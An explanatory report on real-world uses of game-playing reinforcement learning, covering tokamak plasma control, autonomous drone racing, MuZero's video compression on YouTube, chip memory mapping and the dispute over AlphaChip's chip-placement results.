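A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Physicists hope to use tokamaks to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. For each new plasma shape, engineers usually calculate the currents for the magnetic coils in advance and then tune several separate controllers to correct errors.

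DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a single network to handle all the magnetic control of the plasma in TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes how the network takes over once a conventional controller has formed the plasma. It reads about 90 measurements and sets the voltages for 19 coils ten thousand times a second. It has 50 millionths of a second to calculate those voltages, which is too short for a search like AlphaGo Zero's, which took about 8,000 times as long per move.

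The team used an actor-critic method, which trains two networks together. The actor chooses the voltages, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. Training makes the actor favour choices with high estimates. The two networks resemble AlphaGo's policy and value networks, without the search that connected them. Only the actor has to run on the tokamak, so the critic could be slower and nearly three times as large. The team also gave the critic a memory of earlier readings, and a critic without one performed worse even with almost five times as many parameters.

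Both networks learned in a simulator that calculates how the plasma's shape and current respond to the coils. The simulator was slow compared with a video game, so the team ran 5,000 copies at once. Training usually took one to three days. A controller trained this way can fail on a real machine if it relies on something the simulator gets wrong, a problem engineers call the sim-to-real gap. Degrave and colleagues designed the training to narrow that gap.

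| Difficulty on the real tokamak | What the team did in training |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings are late and noisy | Delayed the simulated readings and added noise, both estimated from TCV data |
| Power supplies respond late and inaccurately | Added a delay and a fixed error, plus another error that changed from run to run |
| Nobody can directly measure some properties of the plasma, such as its resistance | Drew new values for each run, within ranges from past experiments, and hid them from the controller |
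| Coil currents and other quantities have safety limits | Ended a run with a large penalty if it crossed a limit |
| The simulator is unreliable in some known conditions | Penalised those conditions or ended the run |

The actor couldn't observe the plasma's properties, which changed from run to run, so it had to find voltages that worked across the whole range. OpenAI had trained its robot hand in a similarly varied simulator. The team also used penalties to deal with faults in the equipment. When the current in a coil changed direction, TCV's power supplies sometimes got stuck at zero if the controller set the voltage too low. The team penalised currents near zero, and the controller learned to use a higher voltage when reversing them.

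The rules of Go supply the objective, but a tokamak team has to write its own, which might combine the plasma's current, its position and dozens of points along its edge. With a plain average, a controller could make up for a bad shape with a very accurate current. Degrave and colleagues therefore gave more weight to whichever part was going worst. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, use a compact formula for the same purpose:

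R = Σ wᵢrᵢ, with each weight wᵢ proportional to exp(−5rᵢ)

Each rᵢ is a score from 0 to 1 for one part of the task, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the current scores 0.9 and the shape 0.3. The average is 0.6, but this formula gives 0.33. Raising the current's score to 1 wouldn't increase the total, while raising the shape's score to 0.4 would increase it to 0.44.

Degrave and colleagues' controllers worked on the TCV tokamak without further training. In a basic test, the typical error in the position of the plasma's edge was 0.75 centimetres, against a goal of 2 centimetres. Other controllers produced shapes that physicists were studying for future reactors, and one held two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second. A conventional controller could probably have done that too, but only after a lot of design work, whereas the team just changed the starting conditions and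 the reward.

The results came out in February 2022, nearly six years after the Go match. A 2023 follow-up on the same machine, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, lists significant drawbacks compared with conventional control, including lingering errors and long training times. In simulation, its improved method controlled the plasma's shape up to 65% more accurately and learned new tasks at least three times as fast.

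Other groups took up the idea. By October 2026, Adishchev and colleagues could list five tokamaks on which researchers had demonstrated magnetic control by reinforcement learning. One is DIII-D in San Diego. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained each controller in less than a day on a small computing cluster. The controllers worked from the first attempt, but with the early ones the edge of the plasma moved much closer to the wall when conditions differed from those in training. The simulated plasmas had cooled during each run, while stronger heating in the experiment kept the pressure up. The team then trained new controllers on pressures that stayed constant during a run, using measured profiles, and these kept the shape within about 1.5 centimetres of the target. The controllers ran only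 at the end of each experiment, to avoid disturbing other scientists' work.

Some fusion researchers are now moving away from reinforcement learning. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained by supervised learning on about 2.2 million solved examples and used on TCV. The team includes five of the people behind the 2022 work. The network outputs target coil currents, and conventional controllers carry them out. Wang and colleagues point to concerns about whether reinforcement learning transfers reliably from simulation and fits with the systems that protect the machine. But when their own system began a planned early shutdown, TCV's protection system wrongly classified the rapid fall in current as a loss of control and switched off equipment, which caused an actual loss of control.

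Work on reinforcement learning for tokamaks continues, however. *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026) uses a form of it that learns from recorded data, and thanks colleagues at DIII-D for help with deployment. In 2022, Degrave and colleagues had doubted that past experiments were varied enough for this approach, particularly for plasma shapes nobody had tried. Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025) reported that DeepMind would explore how its software could help run SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems was building in Massachusetts and planned to turn on fully in late 2026 or early 2027. Learned control has been demonstrated only on research tokamaks, so we don't yet know how long it would take to reach a working power plant.

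### Racing drones against human champions

Drone racing is closer to a game than the other cases because it has human opponents and a clear winner, but it takes place in the physical world. Pilots steer small four-rotor drones through a series of gates at more than 100 kilometres an hour, watching video from an onboard camera. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues built Swift, a drone that flies itself using only onboard sensors and computing (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023).

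Conventional software and a neural network work out where the drone and the next gate are. A second, very small network turns those positions into flight commands. It was trained by model-free reinforcement learning, with rewards for getting closer to the next gate, keeping that gate in view and flying smoothly. Training ran for 100 million simulated steps and took 50 minutes on one workstation, far less computing than AlphaZero had needed.

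Swift's network needed a second round of training because the simulator didn't match the real drone closely enough. At racing speed, the camera image blurs, the estimated position drifts, and the air's force on the drone is hard to calculate. Kaufmann and colleagues flew three practice runs, about 50 seconds in all, while external cameras recorded the drone's true position. They used these recordings to measure the simulator's errors, added corrections for them, and continued training in the corrected simulator. The corrections were specific to one drone on one track, whereas the tokamak team had prepared its controller for a wide range of possible plasmas.

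Swift, an autonomous drone, raced three human pilots in a hangar near Zurich in June 2022, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. It won five of nine races against Alex Vanover and four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta, who had both won international titles, and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper, a three-time Swiss champion. It also set the fastest time, by half a second. Its advantages included motion sensors and much faster reactions, although the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often. Eight of its ten losses involved a collision with a gate or the other drone. It couldn't recover from a crash, and a change in the lighting could make it fail.

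By April 2025, the method had also worked on a track other than its designers' own. At a competition in Abu Dhabi, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions. It used a single camera and a neural network that controlled the motors directly, which had also learned by reinforcement learning in simulation.

These drones count as partial transfer by the grades used here, but the evidence that their methods came from AlphaGo is weak. Kaufmann and colleagues cite Go as one of several games in which deep reinforcement learning had beaten people. The drones' training algorithm came from OpenAI, and autonomous drone racing competitions already existed in 2016.

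### Why tree search is so rare

The balloon, tokamak and drone controllers all used model-free reinforcement learning, even though simulators were available for training them. Luo and colleagues' cooling program is a little closer to search because it compares many possible actions, but it doesn't look ahead through sequences of them.

Lack of time is one reason to avoid search, and the tokamak is the extreme case. Loon had minutes to decide, but Candido still thought search unsuitable. He estimated that there were something like 3⁹⁶⁰ possible decision sequences (the online text has lost the raised exponent) and said that search gave poor results even with heavy pruning. Training did most of the computation before the flight, so steering a balloon took only a quick calculation.

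Planning ahead also depends on the accuracy of the model. In Go, the model is always accurate because it is the rules of the game. With an inaccurate model, a planner looking for the best path can easily find one that works only because the model is wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift in simulation with a conventional planner that calculated the fastest possible path and then followed it. With a perfect model of the drone and perfect knowledge of its position, the planner had the fastest lap. When the researchers made either of these realistic, it couldn't complete a lap. Two learned controllers without Swift's corrections also failed, so leaving out the planning isn't enough to make a controller robust.

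A Google team did use look-ahead for another part of data-centre cooling, the temperature and airflow on the server floor. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that learned a model of the floor from data. Model-predictive control uses such a model to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out the start of the plan, then plans again from new readings. The system learned to regulate the floor safely within a few hours. Like MuZero, it planned with a learned model, but it did not use tree search or train on search results.

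Tesla came much closer to AlphaGo's method with a parking planner presented in August 2021. To find a path into a parking space, a standard search guided by straight-line distance examined nearly 400,000 positions, and adding information about the route cut this to about 22,000. Monte Carlo tree search guided by a neural network needed fewer than 300. Tesla didn't publish a paper about the planner, so it is hard to tell how it was trained or how much of it reached customers' cars. Parking suits tree search unusually well because the car moves slowly, the obstacles mostly stay still, and simple geometry predicts where each turn of the wheel will take the car.

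## How did a game-playing algorithm come to compress video?

In February 2022 DeepMind announced that YouTube was compressing videos with a version of MuZero. Unlike the builders of the balloon, tokamak and drone controllers, the team kept nearly all of the game-playing method: the learned model, the tree search, and the training on the search's results.

### Sharing out the bits

A video is a series of still pictures, or frames. Sending every frame in full would take too much data, so a program called an encoder stores most frames as changes from other frames. It also rounds off those changes. Coarser rounding saves data but makes the picture worse.

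In VP9, a video format that YouTube uses widely, a number from 0 to 255 called the quantisation parameter (QP) sets how coarsely each frame is compressed. Rate control means choosing the QPs, one frame at a time, so that the video looks as good as possible without exceeding a limit on its total bits. Engineers usually state the limit as a bitrate, the average number of bits per second of video.

*MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a video that starts with someone talking and ends with sports highlights. An encoder that uses too many bits on the talking has too few left for the sports. Frames also depend on each other, so storing one frame accurately can reduce the bits needed for all the later frames that refer back to it.

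A five-second clip has 256¹⁵⁰ possible QP sequences, or about 10³⁶¹, according to *Neural Rate Control for Video Encoding using Imitation Learning* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2020), so trying them all is impossible. Encoding a single frame takes at least a few hundred milliseconds, whereas an Atari simulator runs about 6,000 steps a second.

### Rate control as a game

Mandhane and colleagues turned the task into a game for one player.

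| Part of the game | In rate control |
|---|---|
| State (the position on the board) | Statistics on every frame from a quick first pass through the video; the QP, size and quality of each frame encoded so far; the type of the next frame; the length of the video; the target bitrate |
| Action (a move) | A QP from 0 to 255 for the next frame |
| End of an episode (the end of a game) | The encoder finishes the last frame, which fixes the video's quality and bitrate |
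| Constraint | The bitrate must not exceed the target, which ranged from 256 to 768 kilobits per second |

They measured quality by PSNR, which compares the stored pixels with the originals:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

A mean squared error of 65 gives 30 decibels, and an error a tenth as large gives 40.

MuZero suited this problem because it doesn't need the real encoder during its search. For each frame in a training video, it ran 200 simulations inside its learned model of how the encoder would respond, before the real encoder stored the frame with the chosen QP. The team also trained the network to predict the size and quality of each frame just encoded, and the final bitrate and quality of the whole video. These extra predictions were crucial for learning a model good enough to search with.

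### Winning against its own record

The hard part was defining the reward. A game of Go has a winner, but a compressed video has to be judged on both quality and size, and what counts as good depends on the video. At the same bitrate, a video of a person talking might reach a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 45 decibels, while a basketball game reaches only 30. If the reward were simply the PSNR, much of it would depend on which video was being compressed.

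The usual way to handle a limit is to subtract a penalty for breaking it, such as λ times the excess bitrate. But the right λ varies with the video and the target. The team tried this method with MuZero and found it difficult to tune. Their best version needed more than three times as many bits as the standard encoder for the same quality.

They replaced the penalty with what they called self-competition. For each combination of video and target bitrate, the program keeps a moving average of the quality and bitrate it has achieved. After each new attempt it applies two rules:

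- If the new attempt or the average is over the limit, the attempt wins if it exceeds the limit by no more than the average does.
- If both are within the limit, the attempt wins if its quality is at least as high as the average.

A win earns +1 and a loss −1, the same rewards as in Go. The program then updates the average, and in the published settings the latest attempt makes up 90% of the new value.

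Here is an invented example with a target of 500 kilobits per second:

| Episode | Average beforehand | New attempt | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.0 dB at 490 | 39.0 dB at 520 | −1 |
| 2 | 38.9 dB at 517 | 38.4 dB at 490 | +1 |

The first attempt has better quality than the average but loses because it exceeds the limit, and it pulls the average over the limit too. So the second attempt wins just by getting back under 500, even though its quality is below the average. The average is now 38.45 decibels at about 493, so a third attempt has to beat 38.45 decibels and stay within the limit. The program learns to stay within the limit first and improve the picture second, and the standard rises as it gets better. Easy and hard videos both produce wins and losses, so nobody has to work out how difficult each video is.

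This isn't quite self-play, because the game has only one player. Other researchers had already rewarded programs for beating their own past results, though apparently not in problems where the program also had to stay within a limit. A drawback is that the program has to encode every training video several times at each target before its average is reliable, which could take a lot of computation with a very large collection.

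The team trained the algorithm on 20,000 short videos. Training took 15 hours on six of Google's specialised chips, with 3,000 ordinary processor cores running the encoder.

### How much it saved

The test compared MuZero with the standard rate control in libvpx, the open-source VP9 encoder, on 3,062 five-second clips from a public collection of YouTube videos. At equal PSNR, MuZero's videos needed 4.7% fewer bits on average. A variant that was also rewarded for saving bits when it couldn't improve the picture needed 6.3% fewer. MuZero exceeded the target bitrate in about 20% of cases, compared with 64% for libvpx.

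The saving depends on how quality is measured.

| Measure of quality | MuZero | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (error in the pixels) | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| SSIM (similarity of local structure) | 3.7% | 5.1% |
| VMAF (designed to match viewers' judgements) | 0.5% | 1.9% |

The saving is largest when measured by PSNR, as expected, because the training reward used PSNR. But most of the saving disappears on the measure meant to reflect what viewers see.

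MuZero used tree search in training but not in these tests, because rate control has to be quick. For each frame, the encoder used whichever QP had the highest probability according to the trained network. AlphaGo Zero was far weaker without search, but here the network alone beat the standard encoder.

It is also unclear how much the game-playing method contributed, because many of the same people had already done well without it. In 2020 Mao and colleagues used a trial-and-error optimiser to find good QPs for 1,600 videos, one video at a time, then trained a network to imitate the results. The network's median saving on 200 new videos was 8.5%. That figure isn't directly comparable with MuZero's, since the encoder settings and test videos were different, and this network exceeded the bitrate limit more often than libvpx did. MuZero needed no examples to imitate and kept to the limit better,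 but supervised learning might still have brought YouTube a similar saving.

### What YouTube used

DeepMind was considering video compression soon after it published MuZero in November 2019. BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube* reported in December 2020 that the company was already trying MuZero on the problem, though Silver wouldn't say when Google might use it. Silver told Kahn (2020), in *DeepMind unveils new details of game-mastering A.I*, that early experiments suggested a saving of about 5%.

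Fourteen months later, DeepMind announced in *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) that the system had launched on "a portion of YouTube's live traffic", meaning videos that real users were watching. It had reduced the bitrate by an average of 4% across a large and varied set of videos. DeepMind said that quality had not suffered but did not say how it measured quality on YouTube.

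It is uncertain how much of YouTube used the system. Anton Zhernov, one of the researchers, said it was active on most but not all of the site's videos (Kahn, 2022, *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go*). More than a year later, Google DeepMind's *YouTube* (2023) still referred only to "some" of the traffic. "Some" is the safer wording because the company used it twice in its own publications.

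The system also made a mistake with slideshows that a person probably wouldn't. It often put bits into the transitions, where the picture was changing, and too few into the slides that people wanted to look at. YouTube's engineers fixed this with hand-written rules for slideshows.

Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (June 2023) reported that MuZero was now also helping to decide how to group frames and which frames others should refer to. This saved more bits, but the company gave no figure. Google DeepMind's undated web page *AlphaZero and MuZero* describes the work on YouTube in the present tense, but this is only weak evidence that YouTube still uses the system, because companies often leave such pages unchanged for years.

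AOMedia's *How Google Uses AV1 to Drive Innovation* describes YouTube's use of AV1, a newer format. Mandhane and colleagues expected their method to work with other formats, but there is no public sign that Google has extended MuZero to AV1. Researchers still use reinforcement learning for rate control. For example, *Reinforced Rate Control for Neural Video Compression via Inter-Frame Rate-Distortion Awareness* (2026) applies it to encoders that are neural networks, using an actor and a critic like the tokamak controller's.

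### Placing data in a chip's fast memory

DeepMind also tried using MuZero to manage memory on the chips that run neural networks. These chips have a small, fast memory and a large, slow one. Before a program can run, a compiler translates it into instructions for the chip and decides which data to keep in the fast memory, and when. Google's compiler, XLA, makes these decisions with rules that experts have refined over years.

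Wang, Sazanovich and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Memory Mapping Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned memory mapping into another single-player game. The player goes through the data in the order the instructions use it. For each piece, it can copy the data into fast memory, keep using a copy that is already there, or leave the data in slow memory. A piece that stays in fast memory for a long time may crowd out something more useful, and copying takes time. A program can have around 10,000 instructions, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible games, compared with about 10⁷⁰⁰ in Go.

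Some choices led to dead ends, where no legal move remained, so the researchers had MuZero keep a backup position from which it could always finish. They trained it from scratch on each program for up to 24 hours and used the best arrangement it found. The answer wasn't needed instantly, so they could keep using the search to the end. Removing either the search or the learning made the results worse.

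Researchers tested MuZero on 60 machine-learning programs, including eight that used a lot of computing at Alphabet. MuZero made 33 of them faster than XLA did. The largest speed-up was 87%, but the worst-affected program ran at about half its original speed, and the average gain was only 0.59%. A hybrid that used whichever arrangement was faster, MuZero's or XLA's, gained 4.05% on average. MuZero also achieved a 5.78% speed-up on one of the 60 programs, AlphaTensor, which DeepMind had built to find faster ways to multiply matrices.

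The worst results came largely from the reward used to train MuZero. Compiling a program to time it could take tens of minutes, too long to do after every game. The researchers instead measured in advance how much time each piece of data would save if it were placed in fast memory, and rewarded MuZero for the total. This estimate tracked the real running time almost perfectly for the three programs with the largest gains, but had almost no relation to it for the two with the largest losses. On those two, MuZero got better at the game without making the program faster.

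Wang and colleagues describe how the hybrid would fit into production but don't report that Google deployed it. AlphaZero also helped assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, reducing the share of underused hardware by up to 19%, but Google DeepMind described this as the result of experimental trials.

### Why the move was quick and the gain small

MuZero reached production on YouTube within two years and three months of its publication, or five years and eleven months after the Lee Sedol match. Both projects count as full transfer because they trained with search and learning together, and their builders say they started from MuZero.

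Video compression avoided most of the problems that slow down work on physical machines. The team trained MuZero with the same encoder software they wanted to improve, so there was no gap between simulation and reality. Viewers' phones and browsers could play the videos without an update. A bad decision would only waste some bits or blur a frame, whereas on a tokamak it can end the experiment. Alphabet owned both DeepMind and YouTube, so the researchers didn't have to find a customer.

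The US Air Force used MuZero even sooner, without DeepMind's involvement. In December 2020, 13 months after MuZero was published, it flew a U-2 spy plane with a radar controller that drew on DeepMind's published work. This was a single training mission with a simulated missile strike, so it counts as a first result rather than production use.

The gains were small partly because engineers had already spent years improving the systems MuZero was competing with. Mao and colleagues' optimiser, which could try many sequences of QPs for each video separately, beat libvpx by an average of 13%. They took that as a rough estimate of how much rate control could improve. If so, a 4% saving may be about a third of what was available, and no method could have saved much more than 13% by choosing QPs alone.

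## Did reinforcement learning improve chip design?

Google researchers have also used reinforcement learning to lay out chips, in a system now called AlphaChip. Google says it has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its own AI chips. Outside researchers who tested the method found that older techniques that needed much less computing power usually did at least as well. The two sides have argued about this for years.

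### Arranging the parts of a chip

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or an arithmetic unit. Each block contains macros, which are large components such as memories, and standard cells, which are tiny logic gates and can number in the millions. Floorplanning means deciding where to put these components after other engineers have decided how they connect. Placement matters because long wires delay signals and waste power, and only so many wires fit through any one area. The macros go first because everything else has to fit around them.

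According to *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021), engineers spend months arranging the components of a chip. Commercial software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate each layout. There are more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways to arrange 1,000 clusters of components on a grid of 1,000 squares.

### How AlphaChip places them

Google first described the method in April 2020 in the preprint *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Mirhoseini and colleagues compare floorplanning to a game in which the pieces, the board and the conditions for winning change with every chip.

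The program starts with a graph neural network, which works on items and the connections between them. It computes a description of each connection from the two components it joins, then a description of each component from the average of its connections. Repeating these steps spreads information across the block. The team trained the network by supervised learning to predict the scores of 10,000 layouts.

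A policy network then takes these descriptions and gives every square of a grid a probability for the next macro, leaving out squares where the macro wouldn't be allowed. The program places the macros one at a time. When it has placed them all, a conventional algorithm adds the standard cells in clusters, pulling connected clusters together and pushing overlapping ones apart. Only then does the program get a score, which is the negative of this cost:

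cost = wirelength + γ · density + λ · congestion

The wirelength estimate for each wire is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around the points it has to join, so a wire whose rectangle measures 4 by 3 millimetres counts as 7 millimetres. Density is the average fullness of the fullest tenth of the grid squares, and congestion is a similar average for the places most crowded with wires. The weights γ and λ set how much density and congestion count towards the total. Engineers call the total a proxy cost because it stands in for the slow calculation of how the finished chip would perform.

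A value network estimates the final score during training, as in AlphaGo, but there is no opponent and no tree search. Mirhoseini and colleagues say that the underlying problem, unlike Go, isn't sequential, and that they placed macros one at a time because this made the constraints easier to handle.

AlphaChip trains on earlier chips, whereas AlphaZero learned each game from scratch. For the main results, the team pre-trained AlphaChip on 20 blocks for 48 hours, then trained it on each new block for up to six more hours.

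This case counts as partial transfer under the grades used here, though its connection to AlphaGo is loose. The system's builders worked at Google Brain, which was then separate from DeepMind. *Placement Optimization with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an earlier paper by Goldie and Mirhoseini, cites AlphaGo among many other works. The system got the name AlphaChip only in September 2024, after Google had merged the two laboratories. Critics told Communications of the ACM that Google was trading on AlphaGo's reputation.

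The Nature paper compared Google's method with the company's engineers and with RePlAce, a leading academic program, on five blocks of Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Every signal on a chip has a deadline. On all five blocks, the latest signal was less late with Google's method than with either alternative. But the total lateness of all signals was lower than in the engineers' layouts on only two blocks, and the wires were shorter on three. This roughly fits the paper's claim that the layouts were "superior or comparable" to those made by people.

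### Was the competition too weak?

The first challenge came from a group of Google employees, whose draft "Stronger Baselines" argued that a well-built version of simulated annealing beat the new method. Simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s, starts with any layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps changes that improve the layout's score. It also accepts some that worsen the score, which helps it escape from mediocre layouts, but it accepts fewer of these as it goes on.

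Google declined to publish the draft in February 2022. *That Chip Has Sailed*, a reply to critics by Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), quotes an internal review committee's finding that the experiments did not support the draft's conclusions. The three say they gave the committee short scripts with which their method beat the draft's version of annealing.

*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), a public evaluation from the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's released code on three open designs with 133 to 324 macros, each in two manufacturing processes. It compared Google's method with human experts' layouts, a commercial tool from Cadence, a program from Nvidia, RePlAce and annealing. Annealing reached a lower proxy cost than Google's method in four of the six cases, and on all 17 of a set of older academic designs.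 On the two larger open designs, the human experts' layouts did better on the measures of the finished chip.

### Was the test fair?

Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego group hadn't run their method properly, mainly because it had skipped pre-training. They compared this to testing an AlphaGo that had never seen a game of Go. The San Diego group responded with a second test, reported in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025.

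| Objection to the first test | What changed in the second |
|---|---|
| It left out pre-training | Used the network that Google had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks and released in August 2024, and also tried pre-training one |
| It used 26 processes to gather experience, against Google's 512, and 8 graphics processors against 16 | Raised the 26 to 256 and kept the 8 processors, citing Google's own advice that this setup was adequate |
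| It stopped training too early | Doubled the length of training and repeated failed runs |
| It used old 45- and 12-nanometre processes, while Google works at 7 and below | Added 7-nanometre designs, including the only one Google has made public |
| It rewrote parts of Google's code | Used Google's own program to calculate the final proxy costs |

The second test covered nine cases. Annealing had the lower proxy cost in six and shorter wires in seven, although AlphaChip had less total lateness in more than half. Cadence's tool produced the shortest wires in eight. AlphaChip did particularly badly on BlackParrot, a processor design with 220 macros, in a 7-nanometre process:

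| Method | Wire (metres) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 8.9 | 1,449 | 58 |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 | 425 | 10 |
| RePlAce | 6.7 | 590 | 0.2 |
| Cadence | 6.1 | 240 | 0.65 |
| Human experts | 6.5 | 357 | Under 12 |

The AlphaChip run would cost about $1,900 at the cloud prices the group quotes, and the annealing run about $31. The difference would hardly matter to a company designing a chip for its own data centres if AlphaChip's layout were better, but in this comparison it was worse.

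The San Diego group did find some benefit from pre-training. They made a version of Google's public design four times as large, with 532 macros. AlphaChip couldn't learn to place these from scratch, but the pre-trained network could. It took 189 hours, though, and annealing produced a layout with 12% less wire in 10 hours. On smaller designs, pre-training saved little time, whereas Goldie and colleagues had reported that an untrained network needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six.

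The group probably didn't just run AlphaChip badly, because their runs on Google's public design reached a lower proxy cost (0.761) than Google's best published result (0.787). But they could not test it on TPU blocks, which the released network was trained on, because those are secret. They were also testing the claims in Nature, so their main comparison used the original method of placing standard cells instead of the better one Google now recommends. AlphaChip as Google uses it today may well be stronger than the version they tested.

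### The other objections

**Help from commercial software.** The released code used approximate positions for every component, taken from commercial design software, which the Nature paper hadn't mentioned. In their first test, Cheng and colleagues found that these positions shortened the wires by 7 to 10% on one design, compared with starting every component at a single point. Goldie and colleagues replied that AlphaChip never receives the positions. They said the preparation step uses them only to group standard cells into clusters of similar size, and that starting every component at one point ruins the clusters. When they left the positions out on a TPU block, the results were no worse. The second San Diego test also found little difference. The original paper should have disclosed the step, but it probably doesn't explain AlphaChip's results.

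Lowering the proxy cost may not produce a better chip. The San Diego group took 30 good layouts and compared their ranking by proxy cost with their ranking by finished quality. Between any two layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost had shorter wires about 70% of the time, but better worst-case timing only about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Goldie and colleagues had responded to a similar result in the first test by pointing out that the relationship was still positive, and that language models also learn from a noisy target. They also objected that the test excluded layouts with high proxy costs. That objection is fair to the method as a whole, since the proxy may still weed out bad layouts, but it's a poor guide to choosing among good ones. The reward MuZero used when placing data in a chip's memory had a similar problem.

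**Commercial tools.** In the best-known critique, *The False Dawn* (2023), Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who had helped write "Stronger Baselines", argued that Google's method lagged behind human designers, annealing and commercial software. Goldie and colleagues called it unfair to compare their method with commercial software released years later, which might have built on their work. The second San Diego test therefore included a 2019 version of Cadence's tool, older than Google's preprint. On a 7-nanometre version of Ariane, a small open processor, Cadence's layout used 13% less wire than AlphaChip's but missed its timing targets by somewhat more in total. Cadence's software also did the final wiring in these tests, which may have favoured its own placements.

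Markov complained that Google had withheld most of the inputs needed to check its results, as well as some steps of the method. Google released its code in January 2022, and Goldie and colleagues say that a second team at Google had reproduced the results before the release. The reinforcement learning code is public, but Google supplied two supporting parts only as compiled programs, without source code. The recommended weights in the cost formula were also inconsistent. The Nature paper gave 0.01 for both density and congestion, the released code used 1 and 0.5, and Google's engineers advised the San Diego group to use 0.5 for both. The group tried all three settings on two designs, and simulated annealing produced better results than Google's method every time.

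Markov also alleged misconduct, including selective reporting, which Goldie and colleagues deny. They point out that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and had not disclosed that he co-wrote one of the two studies his critique relied on. Kahng was a senior author of RePlAce, which the Nature paper claimed to beat. These interests are a reason to rely on tests that others can repeat, and the San Diego group has published its designs, scripts and results.

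Nature announced an inquiry in September 2023 and published an addendum a year later. Goldie and colleagues say the inquiry cleared them, and quote an editor who told them "there is little that actually needs correcting". *AlphaChip (controversy)*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, notes that the addendum disclosed the use of positions from commercial software. Markov told Communications of the ACM that some of the paper's deficiencies remained. The journal's decision to let the paper stand is evidence against serious misconduct, but it doesn't show that AlphaChip is better than annealing. The second San Diego test came after that decision.

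### Use in Google's chips

Goldie and colleagues give the number of AlphaChip layouts in each of four chips. The date for each TPU is its tapeout, when Google sent the final design for manufacture.

| Chip | Date | AlphaChip layouts |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 |
| Trillium, a later TPU | October 2022 | 25 |
| Axion, a general-purpose processor | March 2024 (adopted) | 7 |

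Goldie later raised the count to four generations of TPU in her doctoral dissertation. Outside Google, the chipmaker MediaTek said in 2024 that it had extended AlphaChip to speed up work on its most advanced chips.

Markov suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts to support its research. This seems unlikely, since the TPU is a multibillion-dollar project and its engineers have little reason to accept worse chips for the sake of a paper. Goldie and colleagues say it took a long time to win those engineers' trust, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the usual measures.

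They also describe a blind test from May 2020, in which engineers ranked unlabelled layouts of 20 TPU blocks by their final quality and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. This is the best evidence in AlphaChip's favour, because the test used modern chips and judged the results that matter to designers. But nobody outside Google can check it, because the layouts are secret and the software licences forbid Google to publish comparisons that name the tools.

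Outsiders can run the released code and pre-trained network and compare them with other methods on public designs, but they have to trust Google about the TPU layouts, its internal comparisons and the number of layouts it used. As of November 2025, the San Diego group knew of no published reproduction of the Nature results by anyone outside Google.

### Newer methods

Most researchers still working on the problem now treat AlphaChip as a starting point to improve on. *DiversePlace* (November 2026) describes the early reinforcement-learning methods, including AlphaChip, as slow and often weak at producing legal layouts or handling large designs. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) attributes AlphaChip's need for so much training to the lack of any reward until the layout is finished, and proposes learning a reward from expert layouts instead. *See it to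 Place it* (2026) uses Google's Gemini, a model that can interpret images, to guide another placement program.

Researchers have also applied search to chip design, though several years later. *RollPlace* (2026) places macros using Monte Carlo rollouts, a kind of trial continuation that the 2016 version of AlphaGo also used. It had the best results on six of eight circuits from a 2005 contest. Those results measure only the estimated wire length between macros on old designs, so they don't show whether search would produce better modern chips. The San Diego group makes the same criticism of most of the newer research.

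Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a company, Ricursive Intelligence, to automate chip design. In November 2026 it released a language model with 65 billion parameters and said that an internal version powers its design platform. The company's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* gives the model's scores on programming tasks but no results for chip layouts, so it adds no evidence on AlphaChip.

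### What a forecaster can record

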